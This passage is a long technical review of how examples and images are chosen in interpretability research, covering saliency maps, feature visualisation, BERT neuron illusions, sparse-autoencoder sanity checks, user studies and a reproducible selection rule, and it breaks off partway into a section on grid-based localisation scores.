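The best defence of saliency maps is that they suggest experiments few people would otherwise think of, such as tampering with the score display in Amidar, which the maps had highlighted. Similarly, Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study a Ms. Pac-Man agent that kept running into ghosts. The maps showed that the agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and found that it received zero for being caught, which anyone can check without trusting the maps.

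The researchers also tested their saliency method on agents with a known flaw. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed an expert's next move, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. The two kinds of agent looked alike when playing, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, the share who chose correctly rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. They had already watched the same videos without maps, so a second viewing may have helped, but many said they changed their minds because of "the green dots", meaning the hints.

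In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), however, object saliency maps did not significantly improve people's predictions of Pac-Man's moves. People who saw the maps were 58.0% accurate, compared with 56.5% for a control group. The hint pixels may also have been an unusually easy case, since normal play would not explain a bright row at the edge of the screen.

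*Understanding RL Vision* tests an interpretation of saliency maps from an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The maps suggested that certain internal features detected buzzsaws, so the researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to those features. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. The article labels several of its example videos "cherry-picked", but this does little harm because the claim is based on the 10,000 levels.

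The failure rates also showed that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which were not apparent from the maps. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting them, far more than after the edit.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the case of the hint pixels, where Greydanus and colleagues had planted the answer themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, and their version matched the original emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now compare a map with a fully known mechanism. But that mechanism is the console's, and a neural network trained to play on it is as opaque as before.

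## Hand-picked units and strongest examples compared with random ones

A saliency map explains a network's response to one image. To find out what a unit responds to in general, researchers often use feature visualisation, which produces a synthetic image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Researchers who publish these images choose which units to show as well as which photographs, and they have many units to choose from. Inception V1, an image classifier used in much of this research, has over a thousand feature maps in its last module alone.

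The procedure starts from random noise. The researcher runs the noise through the trained network, uses the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation (the strength of its response), and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. A common form of the goal is

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the activation caused by image x, usually averaged over all positions of a feature map, and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. Without some constraint of this kind the result looks like noise, so researchers add constraints until the images become easier to interpret. The clarity of the final image therefore depends partly on whoever designed the constraints.

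The reader's impression also depends on which units the author shows. Authors want to convince readers that units detect recognisable things, so they have a reason to leave out muddled images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the source of the best-known version of the method, presents a selection of particularly interpretable feature maps in its appendix. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had already questioned in 2015 whether such images are representative of a network's units as a whole.

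### Predicting what excites a feature map

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much these images help people. Participants looked at two photographs and chose the one that strongly excited a certain feature map of Inception V1. Except in a control condition, they also saw nine reference images that excite the feature map strongly and nine that excite it as little as possible. These were synthetic images made with the 2017 method in some rounds and photographs in others. Participants also rated their confidence and learned the right answer after each choice.

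To choose the photographs by rule, the researchers ran all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set through the network, sorted them by how strongly they activated the feature map, and drew from both ends of the list. Different participants saw different photographs, so the results don't depend on a few that happened to work well.

Ten people with experience of image networks took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Guessing would give 50%, and without any references they did little better than that. With photographs they were also more confident than with synthetic images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

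The second experiment tested 10 experts and 13 non-experts on 80 feature maps. With the full set of references, participants were again more accurate with photographs (91 ± 3%) than with synthetic images (72 ± 4%). When they saw just one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, as in many published figures, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. The experts did no better than the others (p = .44).

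Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural images, which seems right. Synthetic images also activate feature maps about ten times as strongly as photographs. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the synthetic images showed hardly any meaningful features.

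### Do hand-picked feature maps do better?

The first experiment also directly tested the effect of hand-picking feature maps. Inception V1 has nine modules, each of which processes its input in four parallel branches. Three branches use filters of different sizes, and the fourth starts by pooling neighbouring values. The researchers drew one feature map at random from every branch of every module, 36 in total, and added nine hand-picked ones, one per module.

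Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked feature maps, but the difference was not statistically significant with synthetic references (p = .18) or with photographs (p = .59). A p-value of .18 means that if hand-picking made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in 18% of such experiments. Borowski and colleagues conclude that the selection of feature maps is a minor issue.

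However, when the researchers combined the answers for both kinds of reference image in an analysis of variance, reported in their appendix, they found a significant advantage for hand-picked maps (F(1,9) = 6.14, p = .035). The combined test uses more data, which helps it detect a small effect, but unlike the separate tests, it assumes normally distributed errors. With ten participants, neither result deserves much weight. The researchers say that hand-picking may have an effect but that any effect is small, which is a better summary than "no difference".

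The experiment is good evidence that feature visualisation also works on units that nobody selected for their clarity. Four fifths of the feature maps were chosen at random, so the overall average of 82% comes mostly from them. The average would have been much closer to 50% if only the published examples had been informative.

The experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage for hand-picked maps. Ten people judging nine maps give 90 answers for each kind of reference image. If the true success rate is 82% and the answers are independent, the measured percentage has a standard error of about four points, so hand-picking could add several points without being detected. The small number of maps limits the comparison even more than the small number of people. A single map that everyone got wrong would lower the hand-picked average by 11 points, and the statistical tests account for variation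 between participants but not between maps.

All nine hand-picked maps came from the pooling branch, while only nine of the 36 random maps did, so the comparison mixes the effect of hand-picking with any difference between branches, although accuracy was high in all four. The 2017 appendix had no suitable maps for the last two modules, so Borowski and colleagues chose those themselves. One of their two choices was among the easiest in the experiment, with all ten participants answering correctly under both kinds of reference.

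The photographs participants had to judge were also extreme. The weakly exciting one always came from the bottom 20 of the 50,000, and the strongly exciting one came from ranks 91 to 110 because of a small programming error that the researchers report. They wanted to measure the best possible performance, and they warn that less extreme photographs might give different results. Extreme photographs make the questions easy, which leaves little room for a difference between hand-picked and random maps. Participants already scored 92% with photographs as references, so they could hardly have scored much higher on hand-picked maps.

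Easy questions also let people succeed without understanding what a feature map detects. Some participants looked for the photograph that resembled the weakly exciting references and chose the other one. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants found the right answer, and don't know how they did it. Researchers pick feature maps for publication because the images look meaningful, but people might also guess accurately about a random map with no nameable meaning when the photographs excite it very strongly or very weakly.

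The participants' impressions support this distinction. Before the main task, they rated from −100 to +100 how intuitively the synthetic images of three feature maps explained photographs that strongly activated those maps. All three maps came from the 2017 hand-picked selection, yet the average rating was close to neutral, and individual ratings varied greatly.

There were also some clear failures among the random maps that the averages don't show. For one map, only four of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another, these results were reversed. A figure containing only hand-picked maps would leave out such cases even if hand-picking had almost no effect on average. A stronger test would take the hand-picked and random maps from the same branches, use many more maps, and include photographs with middling activations as well as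 extreme ones.

### What the strongest response leaves out

Intermediate activations matter because the image that activates a unit most strongly may reveal little about how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) express this mathematically in *Don't trust your eyes*. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for image x, and suppose that feature visualisation works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every other image then gives an error of at most half the range. They prove that no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error if f may be any function that a neural network can compute. This is because for every such function there is another with the same two extreme images but very different activations for the rest.

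The theorem covers the worst case. Trained networks may behave more regularly than it assumes, and participants in the experiments above predicted activations far better than chance, at least near the extremes. But any confidence about the middle of the range has to come from evidence other than the extreme images.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether Inception V1 processes synthetic images the same way as photographs. They used units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat", and compared the activations that different images cause in every earlier layer. On their scale, two photographs of the same class have a similarity of 1, and photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0. A synthetic cat and a photograph of a cat scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference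 could be expected in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and advise researchers to always show real dataset examples alongside the synthetic images.

### The strongest examples of a neuron in BERT

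In the experiments with people, photographs that strongly excite a unit were the better references. Researchers can select them without picking favourites by running a whole dataset through the network and taking the ten images with the highest activation. The examples can still suggest a false meaning, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found with a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

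BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron in the final layer. They ranked 164,246 questions from Quora by how strongly they activated neuron 221. The top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so the neuron seemed to detect questions about songs. But in a collection of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In about 198,000 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set of examples looked convincing, although the model and the selection rule were the same each time.

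To find out how common this was, the researchers had people annotate sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction, and others contained ten sentences drawn at random. A random direction is a random weighted mixture of all 768 numbers, and there is no reason to expect it to stand for a concept. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

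| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random sentences show that the annotators weren't inventing patterns everywhere, although some saw them much more readily than others. One annotator found a pattern for 56% of the directions they judged, while another found more patterns than there were directions. When annotators agreed on a pattern in the top-ranked sets, it usually covered about seven of the ten sentences, so they were seeing something real in the text.

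The 80% for neurons isn't evidence that a neuron has a special role, because the figure for random directions was 82%, and there were too few sets for the difference to mean anything. Anyone who had looked only at neurons would have counted the 80% as a success, even though a researcher who finds a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences would probably have found one for a random direction too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns largely to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives sentences with similar content or form similar lists of numbers, so they form clusters. The sentences farthest along almost any direction in a dataset tend to come from the same cluster, so they have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest cluster along a given direction differs between datasets. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron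 across four datasets, the fourth being a general sample of Wikipedia.

A few unusual sentences also recurred across neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Someone who interpreted those neurons separately would partly have been interpreting the same sentences each time. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most isolated 1% or even 10% of sentences, so the outliers don't fully explain it.

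BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs of a neuron and a word. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four, where chance would produce fewer than one in ten million. So some neurons are related to certain words in all four datasets, but most relationships that look solid in one dataset don't hold in all the others. The researchers could see this only because they looked at all levels of activation, not just the ten top sentences.

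Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. They studied only text and leave images to future work, but image researchers also usually take their strongest examples from a single collection. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, for instance, the reference photographs and the ones participants judged all came from ImageNet. A participant could have scored perfectly on a feature map even if it responds to something quite different in drawings or X-rays.

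### Frozen random parts as a control

Since then, many researchers have moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, small networks that they train on the activations of a larger model. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder stores a direction d for each of these numbers and rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum:

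x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Each position j in the long list is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. They usually interpret a latent as they do a neuron, by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the apparent success comes from training the autoencoder. They froze parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. In one version they froze the decoder's directions, and in another the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent becomes active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or higher. The language model was fully trained in every case, unlike the randomised classifiers in the 2018 test of saliency maps.

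To score interpretability, the researchers drew 200 latents at random and had a language model write a short description of each from up to 15 of its strongest examples. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. Half of them did, at varying strengths, and guessing would score 0.5. This is a much harder test than using the top examples alone, because the description also has to fit weak responses.

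The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87. The best frozen versions also came close to the fully trained ones on two other tests. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a single latent identifies a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on how cleanly changing latents edits a fact in the model's output. A separate experiment with artificial data, in which the researchers knew the true features, raised a similar concern. In its more realistic setting, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

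The claim that random versions "match" trained ones is too strong, though. The interpretability scores come from a single training run. For the other tests, the researchers repeated the training three times, and the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. The headline figures also use the best frozen version for each test, which makes the controls look better, just as picking the best of several maps makes a method look better. The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from a soft-frozen one, which scored only 0.66 on identifying concepts.

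Soft-frozen directions are also not entirely random, because a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction lets each one turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. That is a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any of the directions could turn far enough to match a given feature exactly, but a latent can respond to a feature without an exact match.

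The interpretability score measures when a latent becomes active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version left the encoder free to learn, so the version with a frozen encoder is the stricter control for this score. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Even so, a dictionary of 73,728 latents in which three in ten have a fairly accurate description contains far more presentable examples than any figure could hold, although its encoder weights were never trained. Korznikov and colleagues print latents for future events, measurements and kindness from their partly random autoencoders, chosen from the best of the 200. This is a fair use of selected examples, since they only need to show that such latents exist.

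They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who randomised the language model itself and still found features with sparse autoencoders. A good description of a feature is only weak evidence about how a network works. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. A stronger claim needs an intervention, such as the edit to the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw detectors.

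In their one comparison on images, Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders trained on four layers of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, against copies whose weights were entirely random. For each feature, they showed photographs from four levels of activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile, so that viewers could see whether an apparent meaning held beyond the top examples. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the researchers call the difference "not always sharp". They judged the photographs by eye, included only features that rarely became active, and did not report how many features looked clear in each group.

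## User studies that select their images by metadata

Researchers who worry that their expectations will bias their choice of images can select them by metadata instead. Metadata is the information stored with a photograph, such as its class label, caption, bounding box (a rectangle around an object) or mask (the exact pixels the object covers). Annotators usually record it long before anyone computes an explanation, so a selection rule that uses only metadata can't depend on how a particular saliency map turned out.

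User studies need rules for selecting images more than most experiments do. A participant can judge only a few dozen images in a session, so a handful of oddly chosen ones can change the result.

### Buses and trains that span 30% of the frame

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether saliency maps help people with some machine learning experience make decisions about classifiers. The classifiers detected buses and trains in photographs from Visual Genome, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have boxed and named the objects.

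The researchers counted an image as containing an object only if the object's bounding box spanned at least 30% of both the image's width and its height, so that participants could see it clearly. They counted an image as not containing the object only if the object was missing from both the labels and the caption. They checked the caption because annotators sometimes fail to label an object that is in the picture.

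The researchers also used metadata to build a classifier with a known fault. They trained one network on a balanced set of images with and without buses or trains. They trained a second network with the "bus or train" class filled entirely with cars, vans and trucks, so it learned to detect the wrong vehicles.

Participants first studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions. They then answered 15 questions about which network would do better, 12 of them about individual photographs. In a second task, they saw a photograph next to a copy with a large blurred rectangle in a random position, and predicted whether the good network would change its answer. One group saw no saliency maps. The others saw maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle", a set of artificial maps that the researchers drew by simple rules to point towards the right answer. Some groups saw maps only with the examples,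 and others saw them with the questions too.

| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

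No group differed significantly from the group without maps after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The 48.9% result, where SmoothGrad seemed to do harm, came closest to significance (p = .010, with a threshold of .0083).

The study had only 42 usable participants in seven groups, or about six per group. Its printed margins of error, roughly ten points, are consistent with treating every answer as independent, although each person gave 12 or 15 answers. The real uncertainty is probably larger, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The oracle maps did no better than the others on this test, which may mean that the experiment was too weak to detect even a useful map. It may also mean that people can't read such maps without instruction, since participants interpreted the oracle's simple rules in widely varying ways.

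Their written descriptions point to a possible cost of saliency maps. When the good network had found no bus or train, blurring the photograph didn't change its answer. Of the participants without maps, 83.3% mentioned this pattern, against 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every photograph concentrated on reading each one and missed simple regularities across the set. (The 83.3% is only five people out of six.)

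### 300 right and 300 wrong predictions

A study can also select images by what the classifier did with them. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, asked people to decide whether a classifier's label was right. Participants saw the photograph, the label, the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, an explanation made of similar photographs from the training set. In the "correspondence" versions, boxes also linked five patches of the photograph to five matching patches in each similar one. Two of the classifiers used these patches to choose the label.

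The researchers started with the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They removed any that had no label in ImageNet-ReaL (a corrected set of labels), were greyscale, were under 224 pixels in width or height, or duplicated training images. This left 44,424 photographs. For each explanation method, they then randomly drew 300 photographs that its classifier had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly. They sampled in the same way from an unfiltered set of 5,794 bird photographs.

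The analysis covered 709 submissions, about 60 per method on each set of photographs. On ImageNet, people who used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and saw no explanation did best, with 81.56% correct. Users of the two correspondence classifiers reached 78.87% and 77.23%, and users of a plain nearest-neighbour classifier 75.76%. On the bird photographs, which are harder for lay people, users of the correspondence classifiers did best, with 69.72% for the better classifier against 65.50% for ResNet-50 without explanations.

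The selection rule weakens these comparisons. One classifier may mislabel a photograph that another labels correctly, so drawing 300 errors per classifier gives each group different photographs. The 81.56% may therefore reflect ResNet-50's mistakes being easier to spot, rather than any harm from explanations. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out that the photographs differ. Showing every group the same photographs would remove this difference, but the number of right and wrong labels would then vary between groups.

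The equal split matters as well. If a classifier is right on a share r of photographs, its users' overall accuracy is

A = r · A_right + (1 − r) · A_wrong

where A_right and A_wrong are their accuracy on its correct and incorrect labels. On the birds, users of the better correspondence classifier scored 85.99% and 53.45%, and users of ResNet-50 scored 89.87% and 41.22%. With r = 0.5, as in the experiment, the correspondence users lead by about four points. But both classifiers are right on roughly 85% of the bird photographs, and with r = 0.85 the formula gives 81.1% for the correspondence users and 82.6% for the others. The order reverses once r exceeds about 0.76.

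So the same answers can support the conclusion that explanations help or that they slightly hurt, depending on how often the classifier errs. The equal split is still a sensible design, because people most need help with the classifier's errors, and a random draw would have contained few of them. Researchers who use an equal split should report the groups separately so that readers can apply a different value of r.

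### What these studies found about saliency maps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), an earlier study from the same group, tested saliency maps directly. The researchers removed greyscale and small images from ImageNet's validation set and sorted the rest by the classifier's confidence and whether its label was right. Images counted as easy if the classifier was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, and as hard if it was confident and wrong or unconfident and right. Splitting the easy, middle and hard groups by whether the label was right gave six bins, and the researchers drew 50 photographs at random from each. They added 150 adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to make the classifier err.

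The 161 participants who qualified for the ImageNet part judged whether the classifier's label was right. Those who saw only the classifier's confidence were correct 72.44% of the time. Accuracy was 72.58% with Grad-CAM maps, 73.85% with extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label, and 76.08% with three similar training photographs.

The study also had a control similar to the edge detector in the 2018 randomisation study. One group saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph and has no access to the classifier under test. This group's accuracy was 72.06%, not significantly different from that of the groups shown real saliency maps, so participants gained no measurable advantage from any information about the classifier in the real maps.

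In the ImageNet set, two thirds of the labels were wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues (2021) left out the adversarial images and weighted each bin by how common such photographs are, the maps looked better. Accepting or rejecting labels automatically by confidence was 80.79% accurate. People who saw the confidence were 84.79% accurate, and those with maps were six to eight points more accurate than the automatic rule. But the object-highlighting program also improved people's accuracy, so the gain with maps is poor evidence that people had learned the classifier's reasons. On photographs of dog breeds, which again included adversarial images, people were less accurate with either extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs than with confidence alone.

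*HIVE* used photographs from the same bird collection and from ImageNet. Participants tended to believe any single prediction they saw, and with Grad-CAM on birds they accepted 67.2% of the wrong ones. To limit this confirmation bias, *HIVE* introduced a "distinction task", in which participants saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and had to pick the right class. They had to weigh a plausible map for one class against three others, and they couldn't answer from their own knowledge because the class names were missing.

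On this task, participants with Grad-CAM maps found the right bird 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. For ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. People may do well only because the map for the classifier's own answer looks best, whether or not that answer is correct. In support of this, when the classifier was wrong about a bird, participants identified the class it had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps did carry information about the classifier's choice, but a map can be faithful without showing that the choice was a mistake.

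Having participants compare four maps at once limits one source of bias in their answers but does not affect the researchers' own choices. The *HIVE* team had to simplify some explanations heavily before lay people could use them, and another team could reasonably have simplified them differently. The *HIVE* team also tried to present every method as favourably as possible.

A smaller study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), did find a benefit. Its 64 participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, they consulted 12 similar training images, six of which the network had got right and six wrong. Participants who saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps of the training images predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who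 didn't (p = .045).

The researchers drew the 14 photographs at random from those with a middling classification score. In pilot studies, people had found photographs with high scores easy to predict and those near the threshold almost impossible, so the middle offered the best chance of seeing a difference. This is a legitimate way to make an experiment sensitive, but the gain of 5.6 points applies to photographs of middling difficulty and probably overstates the benefit across all photographs. Since everyone judged the same 14, the p-value accounts for differences between people but not between photographs.

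### Random draws, filters and coverage

The simplest selection rule is to draw photographs at random from the whole test set. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often a method succeeds, and the researcher does not have to judge which photographs are suitable. However, most of the sample will be common cases. If a fault affects one photograph in a hundred, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

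Researchers who use metadata filters and strata decide in advance which kinds of photograph matter and how many of each to include. This requires them to know the relevant kinds already. The annotations in Visual Genome would not have led a researcher to add a stratum for a fault that nobody had thought of.

Coverage-based selection looks for variety in the explanations themselves. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it together with LIME, an explanation method that removes random parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Their selection procedure, SP-LIME, starts with a table of weights W, in which Wᵢⱼ is the importance of feature j in the explanation of example i. For text, a feature is a word. The overall importance of a feature is

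Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

and the coverage of a set of examples V is the sum of Iⱼ over every feature that appears in at least one of their explanations. A person can inspect only a limited number of examples, so the procedure looks for the set of that size with the highest coverage.

Finding the best set is too slow, so SP-LIME adds one example at a time, choosing the one that raises the coverage most. Suppose three words have importances of 3, 2 and 1. Document A's explanation uses the first and third words, B's uses the first and second, and C's uses only the second. SP-LIME picks B first, for a coverage of 5, and then A, which adds 1. Document C adds nothing because B already covers its only word. The chosen set always has at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

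The first test of SP-LIME used two text classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on irrelevant details such as message headers and did worse on new websites. Participants saw explanations of six posts and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. With random posts, 75% chose correctly, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and with SP-LIME they did clearly better. In a second test, people deleted words they considered irrelevant. They removed 200 on average with SP-LIME and 157 with random posts, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that these experiments lacked significance tests and a group without explanations. The lack of such a group matters less for comparing selection rules, since both groups had explanations.

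SP-LIME doesn't transfer easily to photographs. The word "Host" is the same feature in every post, but LIME divides each photograph into its own patches, which don't correspond to the patches of other photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, but leave the problem to future work. SP-LIME also needs an explanation for every candidate photograph. They report that each explanation takes ten minutes for an Inception network. At that rate, explaining the 44,424 filtered ImageNet photographs would have taken about ten months on one machine, though current hardware is much faster.

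Even with those problems solved, coverage would be the wrong rule for judging an explanation method. It selects examples after the explanations are computed and favours variety, so the share of good maps among its picks doesn't estimate the share in general. If the explanations are unfaithful, the selected examples will show a range of false reasons. The proper use of coverage is to show the range of things a model may be relying on, after other evidence has established that the explanations can be trusted.

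### What filters leave out

The 30% rule used by Im and colleagues selects for shape as well as size. A box that spans 30% of the width and 30% of the height covers 9% of the image and passes, while a train seen from the side that spans 90% of the width and 25% of the height covers 22.5% and fails. Large, clear, single objects are also easy cases for a saliency method, since even a vague blob in the middle of the photograph will probably overlap them.

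A method that does well on easy photographs may still fail on small or partly hidden objects, but the filter strengthens a finding that a method does badly. Im and colleagues make this argument about their simple task, reasoning that maps that don't help with it are unlikely to help with a more complex one.

Caption checks also remove informative images. If the rule simply searches for the word "bus", a caption that mentions people waiting for a bus would disqualify a photograph of a bus stop with no bus in it, though such an image could reveal a classifier relying on the street scene. Annotators and captions are also likely to miss the same buses, such as small ones in the background, so using both checks catches fewer errors than one might hope. If annotators overlook 10% of buses and captions omit half of all buses, 5% would slip past both if the misses were independent, but with overlap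 the figure could approach 10%.

Labels contain errors too. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.13% to 83.04% when Nguyen and colleagues (2022) scored it against the corrected labels, so a group of "wrong predictions" based on the original labels would include many that were arguably right. In the 2021 experiment, when people had similar photographs to help them, about 63% of the medium-difficulty photographs they misjudged had debatable labels. Dropping photographs without a clear label avoids this problem, but it also removes ambiguous scenes, where people might find an explanation most useful.

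A researcher's preferences can still affect which images a filter selects, because the researcher writes the filter. A researcher who tries five filters and reports the one with the best result has hand-picked a filter instead of an image. If the method has no effect and the five tests are independent, the chance of at least one result with p < .05 is 23%. If the filters select many of the same photographs, the chance is lower but still above 5%.

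Researchers' expectations can also influence decisions that the filter doesn't cover. Im and colleagues chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because their maps were the simplest and also focused on objects related to vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) dropped three methods after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They also hand-picked the ten photographs used to screen participants, and on ImageNet they kept only people who got all ten right. These choices were reasonable, and the maps still did poorly in both studies, but both teams had used the maps' appearance to decide which methods to show participants.

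### A selection rule that a stranger can follow

A selection rule is complete if someone who has never met the researcher can apply it and get the same images. The following invented example is for a study of one saliency method on one ImageNet classifier.

1. Start with all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's 2012 validation set, their bounding boxes and the ImageNet-ReaL labels. Record the version of every file and of the classifier's weights.
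2. Remove photographs without a corrected label, then those whose original label is not among the corrected ones, then greyscale images, then images under 224 pixels in width or height, then duplicates of training images. Set no minimum size for the object.
3. Calculate what share of the photograph lies inside the boxes for the labelled class, counting any overlap once. Sort the photographs into those with under 10%, 10% to 40%, and over 40%. Split each group by whether the classifier's top label is among the corrected labels, which gives six groups.
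4. Sort the remaining photographs by file name and shuffle them once, using a named program and version with the random seed 0. Go down the list and add each photograph to its group, unless the group already has 100 photographs or one of the same original class.
5. If a group runs out of candidates, keep what it has and report the number. Do not loosen the filters.
6. Log every photograph that a filter removed or the draw skipped, with the step and the reason. After the first map exists, remove nothing. If the program fails to produce a map, report it as a failure.
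7. Report the results of each group separately, then an average that weights each group by its share of the filtered photographs. For the figures, print the first two photographs drawn for each group.

The researcher should publish a dated copy of the rule before computing any maps. The rule should include the random seed, because trying 20 seeds and keeping the best draw would be another form of hand-picking. It stratifies by object size instead of filtering by it, because a random map scores higher on a large object than on a small one. The limit of one photograph per class keeps a single common confusion, such as one between two dog breeds, from filling a group, but it also gives rare classes slightly too much weight in the average. The total of 600 is only an example, since the number needed depends on how small a difference the study has to detect.

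Before the study begins, a colleague can run the rule on another computer and compare the resulting list of file names with the original. If the lists differ, the rule still leaves some decision unspecified.

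## Scoring saliency maps against known object positions

Even when a rule selects the photographs for a study, someone still has to judge the saliency maps. Nobody can look carefully at 2,000 of them, and people who judge by eye are influenced by their expectations. A localisation score instead measures how much of a map falls on the object that the network is supposed to recognise. A program can compute it for every image in a test set, so authors have no good reason to evaluate only a few. But the score is misleading when the network used something other than the object.

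### Four photographs in one grid

Scoring a saliency map on an ordinary photograph requires a hand-drawn box or mask around the object, and the network may be relying on something outside it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) reduced both problems in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* by combining four ImageNet photographs in a 2×2 grid. If the top left photograph shows a goldfish and the others show different classes, the evidence for "goldfish" should come from the top left quarter, and nobody has to draw a box or mask.

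For each map, they calculated the share of positive attribution that falls in the target cell i:

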